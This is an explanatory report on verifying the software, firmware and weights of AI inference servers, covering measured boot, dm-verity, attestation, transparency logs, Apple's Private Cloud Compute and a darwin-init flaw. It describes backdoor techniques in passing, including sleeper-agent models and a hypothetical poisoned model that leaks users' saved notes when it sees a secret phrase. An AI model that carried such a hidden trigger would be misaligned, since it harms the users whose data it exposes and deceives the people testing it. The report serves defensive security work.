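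Wheeler applied the test to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that Wheeler had deliberately corrupted. The test caught the corrupted one. Wheeler also proved that, under certain assumptions, a match shows the compiler corresponds to its source code. The original compiler must always give the same output for the same input, and *T* must be able to compile the source code. Neither *T* nor the machine running the test may contain malicious code that affects this particular test.

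That last assumption requires only that *T* does not recognise and corrupt *A*'s source code. *T* could still be malicious in other ways. Defenders can choose *T* after the attacker has acted, or write their own, so an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler the defenders might pick.

A match lets people review the compiler's source code instead of its binary, but they still have to do the review.

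The developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler, used a version of this test. They rebuilt Mes with three versions of GCC on three Linux distributions and got the same file each time. Wheeler thinks this increases confidence only a little, because the GCC versions are closely related and the distributions share many components.

### Starting from 357 bytes

Bootstrapping removes the need to trust an inherited compiler. Guix begins with a 357-byte binary program, small enough for a person to check every instruction. A program like this can build a very simple assembler, which turns short written commands into instructions for the processor. That assembler builds a better one, and many more steps lead to a modern C compiler. People can read the source code for every step after the first.

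This approach assumes that someone has checked the seed and all of that source code, and that the kernel and processor running the process have not been compromised. The kernel is normally built with an older compiler. Ordinary packages in the chain can be malicious too. Malka notes that xz was part of NixOS's own bootstrap process, so the backdoored release was among the files used to build everything else. The backdoor did no harm there only because the attacker had not targeted NixOS.

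Neither method covers all the code on an AI server. Parts of NVIDIA's compiler for GPU code are closed-source, and its driver contains another compiler that can translate code for the GPU while the server is running. Outsiders cannot recompile either without the source code.

### Parts that outsiders cannot rebuild

An AI server depends on several other closed components, including firmware and microcode. Firmware is software that runs inside a device such as a GPU or network card. Microcode controls how a processor carries out some of its instructions, and the processor's maker can update it.

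| Component | What malicious code in it could reach |
|---|---|
| Closed GPU libraries | Weights and prompts in the program that uses them |
| GPU firmware | Potentially everything in GPU memory |
| Network card or disk firmware | Data passing through the device, plus any main memory that the IOMMU lets it use |
| Processor microcode | Potentially everything the processor handles |

NVIDIA has published the source code for the part of its Linux driver that runs in the kernel. But that code relies on firmware inside the GPU, which NVIDIA distributes only as a binary.

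For components like these, operators usually have only a checksum and the maker's signature. A matching checksum shows that the file is the one the maker published, if the operator got the checksum from a reliable source. The operator can also compare it with other customers' checksums to check whether the maker sent the operator a different version. A valid signature shows that someone with the maker's signing key approved the file. Neither shows what source code the file came from or whether that code was safe.

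Signatures also depend on the maker keeping its key secret and on the device checking them properly. In 2022 hackers leaked two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates, and other criminals used them to sign malware. In 2025 Google researchers revealed that several generations of AMD processors would accept microcode the researchers had written, because AMD had used an unsuitable method to calculate the fingerprint it signed. The attack required administrator access to the machine.

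Thompson warned in 1984 that "a well installed microcode bug will be almost impossible to detect". Changes to the chip itself are even harder to find, because two chips cannot be compared as easily as two files. Wheeler cites a 2016 University of Michigan demonstration of a processor backdoor that a single factory employee could add. X-ray imaging may eventually let designers check finished chips against their plans.

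An AI company that buys large numbers of accelerators may be able to persuade the maker to show it the source code privately or let an auditor watch a build. Otherwise, the company can limit what a closed GPU library can reach, for instance by denying the model runner network access. That restriction does not stop malicious microcode, because the kernel that enforces it runs on the processor that the microcode controls.

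### Honest mistakes

A reproducible build also reproduces bugs. Exact rebuilds of the Linux kernels affected by GhostLock, for example, contained that flaw too.

An attacker who plants a backdoor knows about it from the start and can prevent others from using it, as Jia Tan did by requiring a private key. Whoever finds an accidental bug first can exploit it. It can be hard to tell a backdoor from an accidental bug by reading the code alone. Lins and colleagues use the term "bugdoor" for a deliberate flaw that looks like a mistake.

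In 2003 someone tried to add two lines to Linux that appeared to check whether a user was root. The lines used `=`, which sets a value, instead of `==`, which compares two values, so they would have made the user root. Developers caught the change because it was in one copy of the source code but not in the main one. In 2021 Jia Tan submitted a change to the libarchive project that replaced a function with a less secure one, and it was accepted. Lins and colleagues could not tell whether this was part of the xz attack.

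Reproducible builds still help after someone finds a flaw. If operators know exactly which source code each server's software came from, they can work out which servers need the fix.

### What a checksum shows about weights

If the checksum of a weights file matches the one its developers recorded, nobody has altered the file since. Developers can also sign the checksum to show who released the model. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) propose signing as a defence against attackers who replace or alter a published model. Signing does not help if someone interfered with the training. The paper cites 2024 reports that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had fired an intern for such interference.

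Reviewers cannot inspect billions of weights the way they can read a program's source code. Anthropic has trained experimental "sleeper agent" models that behaved well in tests and badly later. An attacker who could alter the training data might similarly teach a model to reveal a user's saved notes from its prompt in response to a secret phrase, and the checksum would still be correct.

A weights file can also contain ordinary malicious code. Some developers store weights in Pickle, a Python format whose files can include commands that run when a program loads them. This is particularly dangerous in the weight loader, which holds the decryption key. Operators can avoid this by using a format that stores only data.

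To check where weights came from, an auditor might try to repeat the training, much as a rebuilder repeats a build. But retraining rarely gives identical weights. One reason is that computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change the result. In the common 32-bit format,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0,

because the computer rounds the first sum back to 100,000,000. In a different order,

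(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

A GPU splits long sums into thousands of small calculations, and the order in which it combines them can vary from run to run, which can slightly change the result. Different hardware or a new library version may also split the work differently. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so tiny differences can grow over many thousands of steps. Training also involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, but developers can record and repeat these.

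Developers can force a fixed order of calculation, which usually slows training, and get identical weights each time they train on the same hardware and software. To repeat this for a large model, an auditor would need a matching cluster of accelerators and enough money to run the training again. Without these controls, the auditor's weights would probably differ even if the developer had been honest, so a mismatch would be weak evidence of dishonesty.

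Developers can instead record the training as it happens. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents a prototype that uses a security chip in the server to link the checksums of the software and training data to those of the finished weights. The prototype covered only fine-tuning (a shorter round of training on an existing model) and worked only with public data. It could not detect poisoned data, so an auditor would still have to examine the data.

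Cryptographers have developed proofs that would let a developer show it trained a model correctly without revealing the data. But in 2025 Meiklejohn and colleagues found none that had been shown to work for large models at a reasonable cost.

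## How does a server prove that it is running the verified software?

Suppose three rebuilders agree on the checksum of an inference server, and reviewers have approved its source code. The company that owns the weights still needs to know that a particular machine is running that build. It cannot rely on the operating system's own report, because a compromised system could report the approved checksum while running something else.

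Usually, each piece of software calculates the checksum of the next one before starting it and stores the result, called a measurement, in hardware that later software cannot rewrite. The hardware can then sign its measurements and send them to someone else to check, which is known as attestation.

### Secure boot and measured boot

A server starts in stages. Firmware on the main board runs first and starts a boot loader, a small program that loads the kernel. Malicious code at any stage can alter everything that starts after it, including the kernel's access controls.

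Secure boot blocks code that no trusted party has approved. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) explains that the firmware keeps an allow list and a deny list of certificates and checksums, and runs only code that matches the allow list and does not match the deny list. The firmware checks the boot loader, which usually checks the kernel. Some machines skip some of these checks to start faster.

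The default allow list for secure boot accepts most mainstream versions of Linux, so secure boot will start both the kernel reviewers approved and an old one with a known flaw. The NSA also points out that secure boot cannot by itself prove its state to an outsider.

Measured boot blocks nothing, but it records what the machine loads. The record goes into the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most servers, which has a set of platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into the registers that record the boot. It can only ask the TPM to combine a new measurement with the current value:

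```
PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ measurement)
```

*H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Suppose the register starts at zero, the boot loader's checksum is *b* and the kernel's is *k*. The register then takes these values:

```
after the boot loader:  R1 = H(0 ‖ b)
after the kernel:       R2 = H(R1 ‖ k)
```

Anyone who knows *b* and *k* can calculate R2. Recording them in the opposite order would give a different number, H(H(0 ‖ k) ‖ b).

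Now suppose an attacker replaces the kernel with a malicious one whose checksum is *k′*. The boot loader records *k′* before that kernel runs, so the register already contains H(R1 ‖ k′) when the attacker's code starts. The malicious kernel can add more measurements but cannot remove its own. To disguise itself, it would need to find a value *x* for which

```
H(H(R1 ‖ k′) ‖ x) = R2
```

With SHA-256, the attacker could do little better than guess, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. These registers return to zero only when the machine restarts, which also restarts the recording.

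A malicious boot loader could record *k* and start a different kernel, but the firmware would already have recorded that boot loader. No earlier code can measure the first code to run, so manufacturers put it in read-only memory or have the processor check it.

Real machines record far more than two components. GRUB, a common Linux boot loader, measures every command it executes and every file it loads, according to GNU. It also measures the kernel command line, which contains the kernel's startup settings. In strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events*, an Ubuntu machine recorded 136 events. The machine keeps these events in an ordinary log, and a remote checker repeats the register calculation for each entry. If a hijacked operating system has changed the log, the result will not match the value in the TPM.

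Operators can use both kinds of boot protection, and the TPM records secure boot's settings in PCR 7. The NSA warns that some administrators wrongly assume that using TPM attestation or disk encryption means secure boot is active.

### Checking a disk one block at a time

Measuring the kernel does not cover the programs and weights on the disk. The kernel can use a hash tree to check each piece of this data as it reads it. Calculating a checksum of the whole disk beforehand would be slow for terabytes of data, and an attacker who controls the storage could change the data after the check.

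Linux has a feature for this, which Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* describes. A tool divides the disk into blocks of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes) and calculates a 32-byte hash of each. It packs 128 of these hashes into another 4 KiB block, hashes that block, and continues until only one block is left. The hash of that last block is the root hash. For one terabyte of data, the tree looks like this:

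| Level | Number of 4 KiB blocks |
|---|---|
| Data | 244,140,625 |
| First level of hashes | 1,907,349 |
| Second level | 14,902 |
| Third level | 117 |
| Fourth level | 1 |

The four levels of hashes take up 7.9 gigabytes, or about 0.8 per cent of the data. When a program reads a block, the kernel hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. It then hashes the block containing that stored hash, and so on up to the root. This takes at most five hash calculations, on 20 KiB of data in total. If any comparison fails, the program gets an error instead of the data.

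An attacker who changed the data would also have to change the hashes above it, including the root hash. The kernel therefore has to get the root hash from a trustworthy source, such as a command line that the boot loader has measured.

The command line can also include options that weaken the check. One makes the kernel log damaged blocks but still pass them to the program. Another makes the kernel check each data block only the first time it is read, so it can miss changes that an attacker makes while the machine is running. A remote checker has to check these options as well as the root hash.

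dm-verity works only on read-only data. That suits the weights, the operating system and the SELinux policy, but not users' saved memory, which changes all the time. Storing the SELinux policy this way stops an administrator from weakening it by editing the file. The policy still has to stop the administrator from loading a different one into the running kernel.

### Checking files when programs use them

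Operators sometimes need to add programs to a running server, which they cannot do on a read-only disk. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can check each added file individually. Before the kernel runs a program or opens another file that IMA's rules cover, it calculates the file's checksum, records the checksum in a log and extends a TPM register, normally PCR 10.

IMA also has an appraisal mode, in which the kernel compares each file with a checksum or signature stored alongside it and refuses to use the file if they do not match.

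Suppose a dishonest administrator copies a weight-reading program onto a server and runs it. If IMA only measures files, the program runs but leaves a record that the administrator cannot erase from the TPM. The next attestation should fail, but by then the administrator may already have copied the weights. Appraisal with signatures would have stopped the program from starting, unless the administrator held a trusted signing key.

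Programs open files in a slightly different order each time, so a checker cannot predict the final value of PCR 10 and has to go through the log, which may list thousands of files. IMA also misses code that an attacker loads directly into a hijacked program's memory, because there is no file to check. Like SELinux, IMA becomes unreliable once an attacker hijacks the kernel.

### Releasing the key to the weights

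The company can store the weights in encrypted form and give a server the decryption key only after attestation. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document from the group that develops internet standards, include protecting a machine-learning model this way among their examples. They leave the details to particular systems, but a typical exchange with the company's key service goes like this:

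1. The server starts, and its security hardware stores the measurements.
2. The server creates a new pair of connection keys. It keeps the private key in its memory and sends the public key to the key service.
3. The key service sends a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before.
4. The server's hardware signs a statement containing the challenge, the measurements and a checksum of the public connection key.
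5. The key service checks the signature against the hardware maker's certificate, and checks that the statement contains the right challenge and connection key.
6. It compares the measurements with approved values, which it can take from a transparency log.
7. If everything matches, it encrypts the weights' decryption key with the server's public key and sends it.
8. The server recovers the decryption key and loads the weights.

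If a check fails, the server has only the encrypted weights. The challenge prevents an attacker from installing other software and resending a statement saved from the approved software. A user's app can run the same checks before it sends a prompt.

A TPM can also do a simpler version of this without a network. According to UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry*, it can hold a secret and release it only when certain registers have particular values, or values that a trusted party has signed. This is convenient for unlocking a disk. But if someone finds a flaw in the approved software, the company has to change the release rule on every machine, because there is no key service where it can block that software.

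### Stopping a relayed statement

If the statement didn't include the connection key, an attacker could present another server's statement as its own. The key service sends its challenge to the attacker's server, which forwards it to a server running the verified software. That server's hardware signs a true statement, and the attacker's server returns it to the key service. The signature, challenge and measurements are all correct, so the key service sends the decryption key to the attacker.

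Including the connection key prevents this. If the attacker's server offers its own public key, that key does not match the checksum in the statement. If it offers the honest server's public key, the key service encrypts its reply so that only the honest server can read it, and the attacker can only pass messages between the two.

Birkholz and colleagues state the general requirement that evidence be tied to the environment it describes. Meeting that requirement depends partly on the approved software. The protection would fail if the honest server let visitors choose the public key in its statement, because an attacker could supply one. It would also fail if someone copied the private connection key from the honest server's memory.

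### How a transparency log works

A company that publishes its approved measurements on its website could show one customer a different list from the one everyone else sees. A transparency log makes this much harder to hide.

The idea of logging software releases comes from website security. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise websites. Meiklejohn and colleagues recount that this led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that website operators can check for wrongly issued certificates. A log of software releases works similarly.

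The log stores its entries in a hash tree. Unlike dm-verity's tree, this tree usually joins hashes in pairs, so proving that an entry is in a log of a billion entries takes about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. A similar proof shows that the latest version of the log still contains everything in an earlier version.

Meiklejohn and colleagues stress that Certificate Transparency detects misuse but does not prevent it. If a company enters a malicious release in a log, servers running that release will pass attestation until someone notices. The log's operator could also, in principle, show different logs to two groups of users, so independent parties have to compare copies to rule this out. Google's claim that logging model signatures makes it impossible to give different users different versions depends on this comparison.

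Tinfoil's *Publish, Audit, Attest* (2025) describes a working example, by a company that sells access to AI models running in confidential virtual machines:

1. GitHub's automated service compiles Tinfoil's public source code and calculates the measurement that the finished software should produce.
2. It publishes a signed entry, containing the measurement, the version of the source code and the build tools, in a log run by Sigstore, an open-source signing project.
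3. When a customer connects, a program on the customer's device compares the log entry with the server's attestation. It refuses to use the server if they differ.

Tinfoil was still working to make its builds reproducible when it last updated this description in September 2025, so customers had to trust GitHub to compile the code honestly. Apple also publishes the measurements of its private AI cloud's software in a log.

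### Modelwrap: checking weights on every read

Confidential virtual machines pose a difficulty for large models. The processor measures the virtual machine when it starts, but the machine loads the weights from disk afterwards, so the measurement does not cover them. Tinfoil (2026) describes a tool called Modelwrap that deals with this by putting the weights' root hash into the measured start-up settings:

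1. Modelwrap downloads a particular version of a model from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and compares the files with the site's checksums.
2. It arranges the files in a standard way and puts them in a read-only disk image, so that anyone who repeats the process should get the same image.
3. It builds a dm-verity tree and calculates the root hash.
4. Tinfoil puts the root hash on the virtual machine's kernel command line, which the processor measures at start-up.
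5. When the inference program reads the weights, the kernel checks each block against the root hash. The program needs no changes.

A customer can run Modelwrap on a public model and compare the root hash with the one in the server's attestation. For a secret model, the customer can at least check that the hash has not changed. This would show if a provider had swapped the weights for a compressed version that gives worse answers.

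None of this hides the weights, so for private models Tinfoil suggests encrypting the disk image and releasing the key only to a virtual machine that passes attestation, as in the exchange with the key service.

In Tinfoil's own tests, the tree added about 0.8 per cent to the size of the image. Building the image took 5 seconds for a 549-megabyte model and 13 minutes 25 seconds for a 554-gigabyte one. Reading the weights from a fast disk took about 80 per cent longer than normal. Once the weights were in GPU memory, the model ran at its normal speed. Tinfoil expected improvements in Linux 6.19 to speed up reading by about 35 per cent.

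These measurements come from Tinfoil, which sells the service it is describing. The 0.8 per cent figure follows from the structure of the tree, however, and others can repeat the tests because Tinfoil has published Modelwrap's source code.

### Sigstore: signing a model

Meiklejohn and colleagues built their model-signing tool on Sigstore, so publishers do not have to look after a signing key for years:

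1. The tool calculates a checksum that covers all the model's files.
2. The publisher logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or Microsoft.
3. The tool creates a temporary pair of keys. Sigstore issues a certificate linking the public key to the account, typically valid for about ten minutes.
4. The tool signs the checksum and enters the signature in Sigstore's log. It no longer needs the private key.
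5. A user recalculates the checksum, then checks the signature, the publisher's account and the log entry.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates that the signature check on a small IBM model fails after someone deletes the model's configuration file.

Calculating the checksums takes nearly all the time needed to sign a large model. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues needed about 32 minutes to sign the 2.3 terabytes of files for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The signature itself took less than a second. Users have to repeat the checksum calculation to verify the model.

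An attacker who takes over the publisher's account could sign a malicious model, and the publisher would have to notice the unexpected entry in the log. Getting publishers to sign at all may be a bigger problem. Fewer than 2 per cent of models on Hugging Face used the site's older signing feature, which required publishers to manage their own keys.

Tinfoil objects that a hostile host could change a model's files on disk after the server checks their signature but before it loads them. Modelwrap prevents this by checking each read, but its root hash does not identify who made the model. An operator could check the publisher's signature while building the disk image, then use dm-verity to check each read from it.

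### Attacks after the server has started

An attacker who exploits a kernel bug after a server has passed attestation can run code in memory without changing the disk, so the boot measurements stay the same. If the key service requests a new statement, the hardware will sign the same correct measurements again. The fresh challenge shows that the signature is recent, but the server may have taken the measurements weeks earlier.

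Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces a statement. Restarting the server removes an attacker whose code exists only in memory, but the attacker can return through the same bug if nobody has fixed it. Restarting also does not recover weights that the attacker has already copied.

A statement can also leave out part of the machine. In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory paper about AI on small devices, Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) point out that measuring the main processor provides no information about an attached accelerator. The same is true in a data centre, where the GPU holds the weights, so the key service needs a separate statement from the GPU and has to check that this statement comes from the GPU attached to that server.

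### Old versions with valid signatures

Fixing a flaw in a program does not cancel the signature on the old version, so an attacker may be able to reinstall that version and exploit the flaw. This is called a rollback attack.

BlackLotus, a Windows malware program, did this with secure boot. NSA's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* explains that the malware installed Windows boot loaders from before January 2022, which had valid signatures but a known flaw. Affected machines still reported that secure boot was on and working. Adding the old boot loaders to the deny list was the obvious remedy, but on many machines the list of checksums was too long for the available memory. Some older machines had the same problem after BootHole, a flaw in several generations of GRUB.

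Attestation makes old versions easier to block because each version has a different measurement. Once a company has updated its servers, it can remove the old measurement from its key service, and no server running the old version will get the decryption key. The company does not have to fit a longer deny list into every machine.

The key service has to keep its own list of current versions, because a transparency log keeps old releases permanently. Finding a measurement in the log shows that someone published that release, but the release may have a known flaw. The rule that lets a TPM unlock a secret for any signed set of measurements has a similar weakness, since the signatures on old sets stay valid. Operators can add a minimum version number, stored in a hardware counter that can only go up, but then they cannot return to an older version if an update breaks something.

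If a flawed version of the server software had access to the decryption key, an attacker may have copied the key. The company should then re-encrypt the weights with a new key, though this does not help if the attacker also has a copy of the old encrypted files.

### Who decides which measurements are acceptable?

Every update to the firmware, boot loader or kernel produces new measurements, and someone has to approve them. Suppose a company's servers use three versions of the firmware, four of the boot loader and five of the kernel. If each machine recorded all three components in one register, there could be 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 acceptable values. With a separate register for each component, there are only 3 + 4 + 5 = 12. This is one reason TPMs have several registers.

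The settings need approval too. An approved Linux kernel can start with SELinux in permissive mode if its command line contains `enforcing=0`. A key service that checked only the kernel's checksum would give the decryption key to a server that was not enforcing its SELinux policy.

Birkholz and colleagues warn that the whole process fails if an attacker can change the approved measurements that the checker compares against. For example, an administrator could add the measurement of a kernel that copies the weights, and the key service would then send that kernel the key. The company can make this harder by requiring several people to approve each change and by running the key service on separate machines with different administrators.

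Manufacturers make some of these decisions before a server arrives. In the PKFail case, some companies sold machines that still contained test certificates for secure boot. Some of the matching private keys had leaked, so attackers could use them to bypass secure boot. The NSA recommends checking the certificates on every new machine.

Most users will rely on the software that connects them to the service to determine whether the server can be trusted. Tinfoil runs the servers and also writes the program that checks them. It publishes the program's source code, so a large customer can inspect the code and compile its own copy.

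## How do private AI cloud services combine these measures, and where have they failed?

Apple, Google and some smaller companies have built AI services in which a user's device checks the server before sending it a prompt. The servers combine most of the measures described so far: a restricted operating system, measured boot, attestation and a public log of releases. The main aim is to keep prompts secret from the company that runs the service. If that company also owns the model, the same measures make it harder for its staff to copy the weights, mostly as a side effect.

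### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests that need a larger model than an iPhone, iPad or Mac can run. The original servers use Apple's own chips and a cut-down operating system based on iOS and macOS. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out five requirements:

| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards, even in logs |
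| Enforceable guarantees | Technical measures enforce the promises, and none of them depends on outside components such as load balancers |
| No privileged runtime access | Apple's staff cannot bypass the protections, even to fix an outage |
| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot go after one person's data without attacking the system broadly |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers are running it |

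All five are about users' data, and none requires the weights to stay secret.

A request goes through these steps:

1. The device contacts the service through a relay run by another company, which hides the device's internet address. It sends a single-use credential that shows the request is valid without identifying the user.
2. A load balancer, which shares out work among the servers, suggests a small group of them.
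3. The device checks each server's certificate and looks for its measurements in the public log.
4. It encrypts the prompt so that only servers that passed these checks can read it.
5. One of those servers decrypts the prompt, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data.

The relay and the load balancer never have the keys to the prompt, so an attacker who hijacks either one cannot read it.

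### What a PCC server can run

Apple signs a list of all the code that a particular server may run. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, loads this list, and nobody can change it while the server is running. Programs also cannot create new code in memory, which closes a gap that Linux's IMA leaves open.

An attacker could still hijack an approved program and misuse its existing code. Apple's processors make this harder by attaching a cryptographic check to the addresses a program uses to find its next instructions. Sandboxing then limits what a hijacked program can reach. The first program to handle a request also has its own memory, separate from that of later stages, for the same reason an operator might split a Linux inference service into a front end and a model runner. Apple wrote the inference control software in Swift, a language that prevents many memory errors.

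PCC servers have no debugging tools, no general-purpose logging, and no remote shell, which administrators normally use to log in and run commands. Only records whose format Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave the server. On an ordinary Linux server, an administrator might accidentally copy a user's prompt while investigating a fault, and a thief with the administrator's password could copy it deliberately.

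Each time a server restarts, the Secure Enclave creates a new random encryption key for the part of the disk that can hold user data and never saves the old one, so anything left there becomes unreadable. Between restarts, the server periodically replaces the memory areas that have handled user data. This should limit leftovers like the copies of old prompts that Ibrahim and colleagues found in llama.cpp.

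These restrictions would also hinder an employee who wanted to copy the weights, because they could not log in or install a copying program. The restrictions do not protect the weights from Apple as a company, because Apple signs the list of permitted code. That hardly matters while Apple owns the model, but it would matter to another company that wanted to run a secret model on Apple's servers.

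### Making it hard to pick a victim

Encrypting each prompt for only a few servers limits what an attacker gains from hijacking one of them. Suppose PCC had 10,000 servers, an attacker controlled one, and each device encrypted its prompt for ten servers chosen at random. The hijacked server could decrypt

10 ÷ 10,000 = 1 in 1,000 prompts.

If someone sent 1,000 prompts, the probability that the attacker could decrypt at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The attacker would also need to obtain the encrypted prompt, which the load balancer would usually send to one of the other nine servers.

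The attacker could not choose whose prompts these were, and would not know who wrote them unless the text identified the author. The attacker would have to compromise both the relay and the load balancer to steer one person's requests to the hijacked server by internet address. The arrangement therefore protects much better against spying on a particular person than against collecting prompts at random.

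### How much can outsiders inspect?

Apple promises to publish the binaries of every PCC release it puts into service, including the operating system, and to publish the start-up firmware unencrypted. It releases the source code for only some of the security-critical parts. *OpenPcc* (2026), which compares private AI services and presents a new one, concludes that outsiders can confirm which PCC binary a server is running but cannot rebuild it, because they lack much of the source code and the details of the build process.

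Researchers therefore have to search the binaries directly. If malware on Apple's build server altered a release, the change would be in those files, but researchers would have to recognise it without a rebuilt copy to compare it with.

Devices could also, in principle, send prompts to software that no outsider has yet been able to inspect, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days after a release enters the log to publish the software, or less if the related updates come out sooner. The log would keep evidence of a malicious release, but the prompts might already have been exposed.

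Apple also provides a Virtual Research Environment, which runs a slightly modified copy of the server software on a Mac. The company pays rewards for reports of serious flaws. In *PCC* (2024), an early assessment, the security company Trail of Bits called the design "exceptional" and ahead of most other cloud AI applications. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) worked out how the software on Apple's mobile devices communicates with PCC. They then used this knowledge to send their own queries and test the model, which Apple had not intended.

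A smaller company, sol pbc, which makes a personal memory app, has gone further towards reproducibility. In *confidential processing is open to everyone*, jer and extro (2026) describe a service it runs on confidential virtual machines in Microsoft's cloud. They built the service's disk image twice from fresh copies of the public source code and got identical files. The build has no network access and fixes the checksum of every input, including the weights and the build tools. As of October 2026, nobody outside the company had repeated the build, so the result does not yet protect users from a fault or an attacker that affects all of the company's own machines. The service protects prompts. Its weights are presumably not secret, because outsiders are invited to repeat the build and would need the weights to do so.

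Some checks on PCC cover people and procedures instead of code. Apple's (2026) report describes its controls, for the year to April 2026, over the system that provisions PCC. Such reports do not usually involve a search for coding mistakes, and PCC had a serious one in the program that sets up each server.

### CVE-2026-20685: a flaw in the start-up program

The first program to run on a PCC server after the kernel is called darwin-init, and it runs as root. It fetches the server's settings, downloads bundles of software, unpacks and installs them, and then starts the normal services. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), published in July by the security company behind the research, explains how a researcher named Drinor broke into this process. Three weaknesses made the attack possible:

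- When darwin-init unpacked some kinds of archive, it did not check the file names inside. A malicious archive could make it write files outside the intended folder, with root's permissions.
- In the published source code, the function for validating a bundle's settings was empty.
- The checksum for each bundle was optional, so an attacker who supplied the settings could leave it out.

The attacker first needed a way to supply those settings while the server was starting. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record, refers to an attacker in "a privileged network position". GCVE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) gives the flaw a medium severity score of 6.5 out of 10. According to that score, the attacker had to be on the same or a neighbouring network but needed no account on the server. The network requirement would have ruled out most people on the internet, but it might not have ruled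 out a dishonest network administrator, and Apple designed PCC to withstand attacks by its own staff.

Drinor used the flaw to redirect the server's telemetry, including telemetry from inference, to a machine the researcher controlled. Telemetry is data about how a server is working, and PCC is supposed to release it only through its restricted logs. According to MITRE's record, the flaw could leak "sensitive information". The record doesn't specify whether that included prompts, and it doesn't mention weights. The severity score is based on the flaw having no effect on data integrity, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that writes files as root.

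Apple fixed the flaw in PCC release 5E290.3 by improving file path validation, and paid Drinor $150,000. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) reproduces an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists no known exploitation. MITRE's record marks every earlier release as affected, although software makers often fill in records this way without testing each version. If the record is accurate, the flaw had existed since PCC's first release.

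Attestation and the signed list of permitted code prevent an attacker from replacing Apple's code, but they do not detect mistakes in it. Attestation would not have revealed this flaw to users, because a server with the faulty version of darwin-init was running software that Apple had approved and logged, so the program's measurement was correct. The signed list would not have blocked the flaw, because an approved program wrote the files.

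Publishing the software helped expose the flaw. Drinor found it with Apple's Virtual Research Environment, and the empty function was visible in the part of the source code that Apple had released. An attacker could have used the same material but would still have needed the right position on the network to exploit the flaw, while a researcher needed only a Mac to find it.

### Running PCC on Google's hardware

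In June 2026 Apple announced that it was extending PCC to Google's data centres for its most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and using software tools. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple developed the new models with technology behind Google's Gemini. The models run on NVIDIA GPUs, in confidential virtual machines on Intel processors. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google's Titan security chip checks that each machine starts correctly.

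Apple no longer owns the building or makes the chips, so it must also defend against the host. It says it does "not rely solely on confidential computing" to stop attacks by someone with privileged access outside the virtual machine. It treats the host's firmware and operating system as part of the trusted computing base and applies the same rules on transparency and staff access to them. According to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, Apple and Google built open-source host software for this purpose. Even if someone finds a way for the host to read encrypted memory, an attacker still has to get past a host that runs only approved software and gives administrators no privileged access. These host protections do not address physical attacks on the memory.

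For components that an attacker could use to leak users' data, Apple requires attestation based on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the hardware and signing key on which a chain of checks depends. An attacker who stole one vendor's signing key could forge that vendor's statement, but the check would still fail without a valid statement from the other. Attestable builds are weakened by their dependence on a single hardware maker, and Apple's requirement reduces that dependence. The requirement would not have helped with a flaw like the one in darwin-init, because both vendors' chips would have correctly reported the faulty program.

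Apple also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of all the Google hardware in PCC, so that an attacker cannot secretly add a machine. The keys that decrypt requests are in a separate confidential virtual machine with no outside input. An attacker who hijacks the inference program may be able to read the prompts it is processing, but should not be able to steal the keys and decrypt other prompts elsewhere.

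Confidential computing should also make it harder for Google's administrators to copy the weights from these servers. But Apple presents the system as protection for users' data, and Google helped develop the models.

flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a critical blog post, objects that Apple repeated its old privacy promise even though its own Secure Enclave was no longer part of the hardware. Users now have to rely on Intel, NVIDIA and Google as well as Apple. The post also points out that without a reproducible build, outsiders cannot confirm that the published source code is what runs on the servers. Apple still decides which software its devices will accept, and promised to publish all the binaries. But it also said that the protections would reach their full strength gradually over the summer preview, so the earliest users did not have all of them.

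### Google's Private AI Compute

Google has a similar service for its Gemini models. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the first version discarded users' data at the end of each session, gave administrators no shell access and blocked outgoing data unless a policy allowed it. Relays run by other companies hid users' IP addresses.

Google's first version differed from PCC mainly in who checked the servers. An Apple device compares a server's measurements with a public log. In Google's version, the company's internal systems checked the measurements and gave each approved server access to a secret key. The user's device then checked that the server could use that key. Google published checksums of the server programs but not the programs themselves, so outsiders could see that a program had changed but could not inspect the change.

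*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes a review that Google commissioned from the security company NCC Group. Ten consultants spent a total of 100 working days on it. They concluded that the design protected users strongly from a rogue administrator, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose users' data. For example, Google could make its central authorisation system approve a modified server that sent copies of prompts elsewhere. The consultants considered some power of this kind unavoidable because Google also designs the chips that process the prompts.

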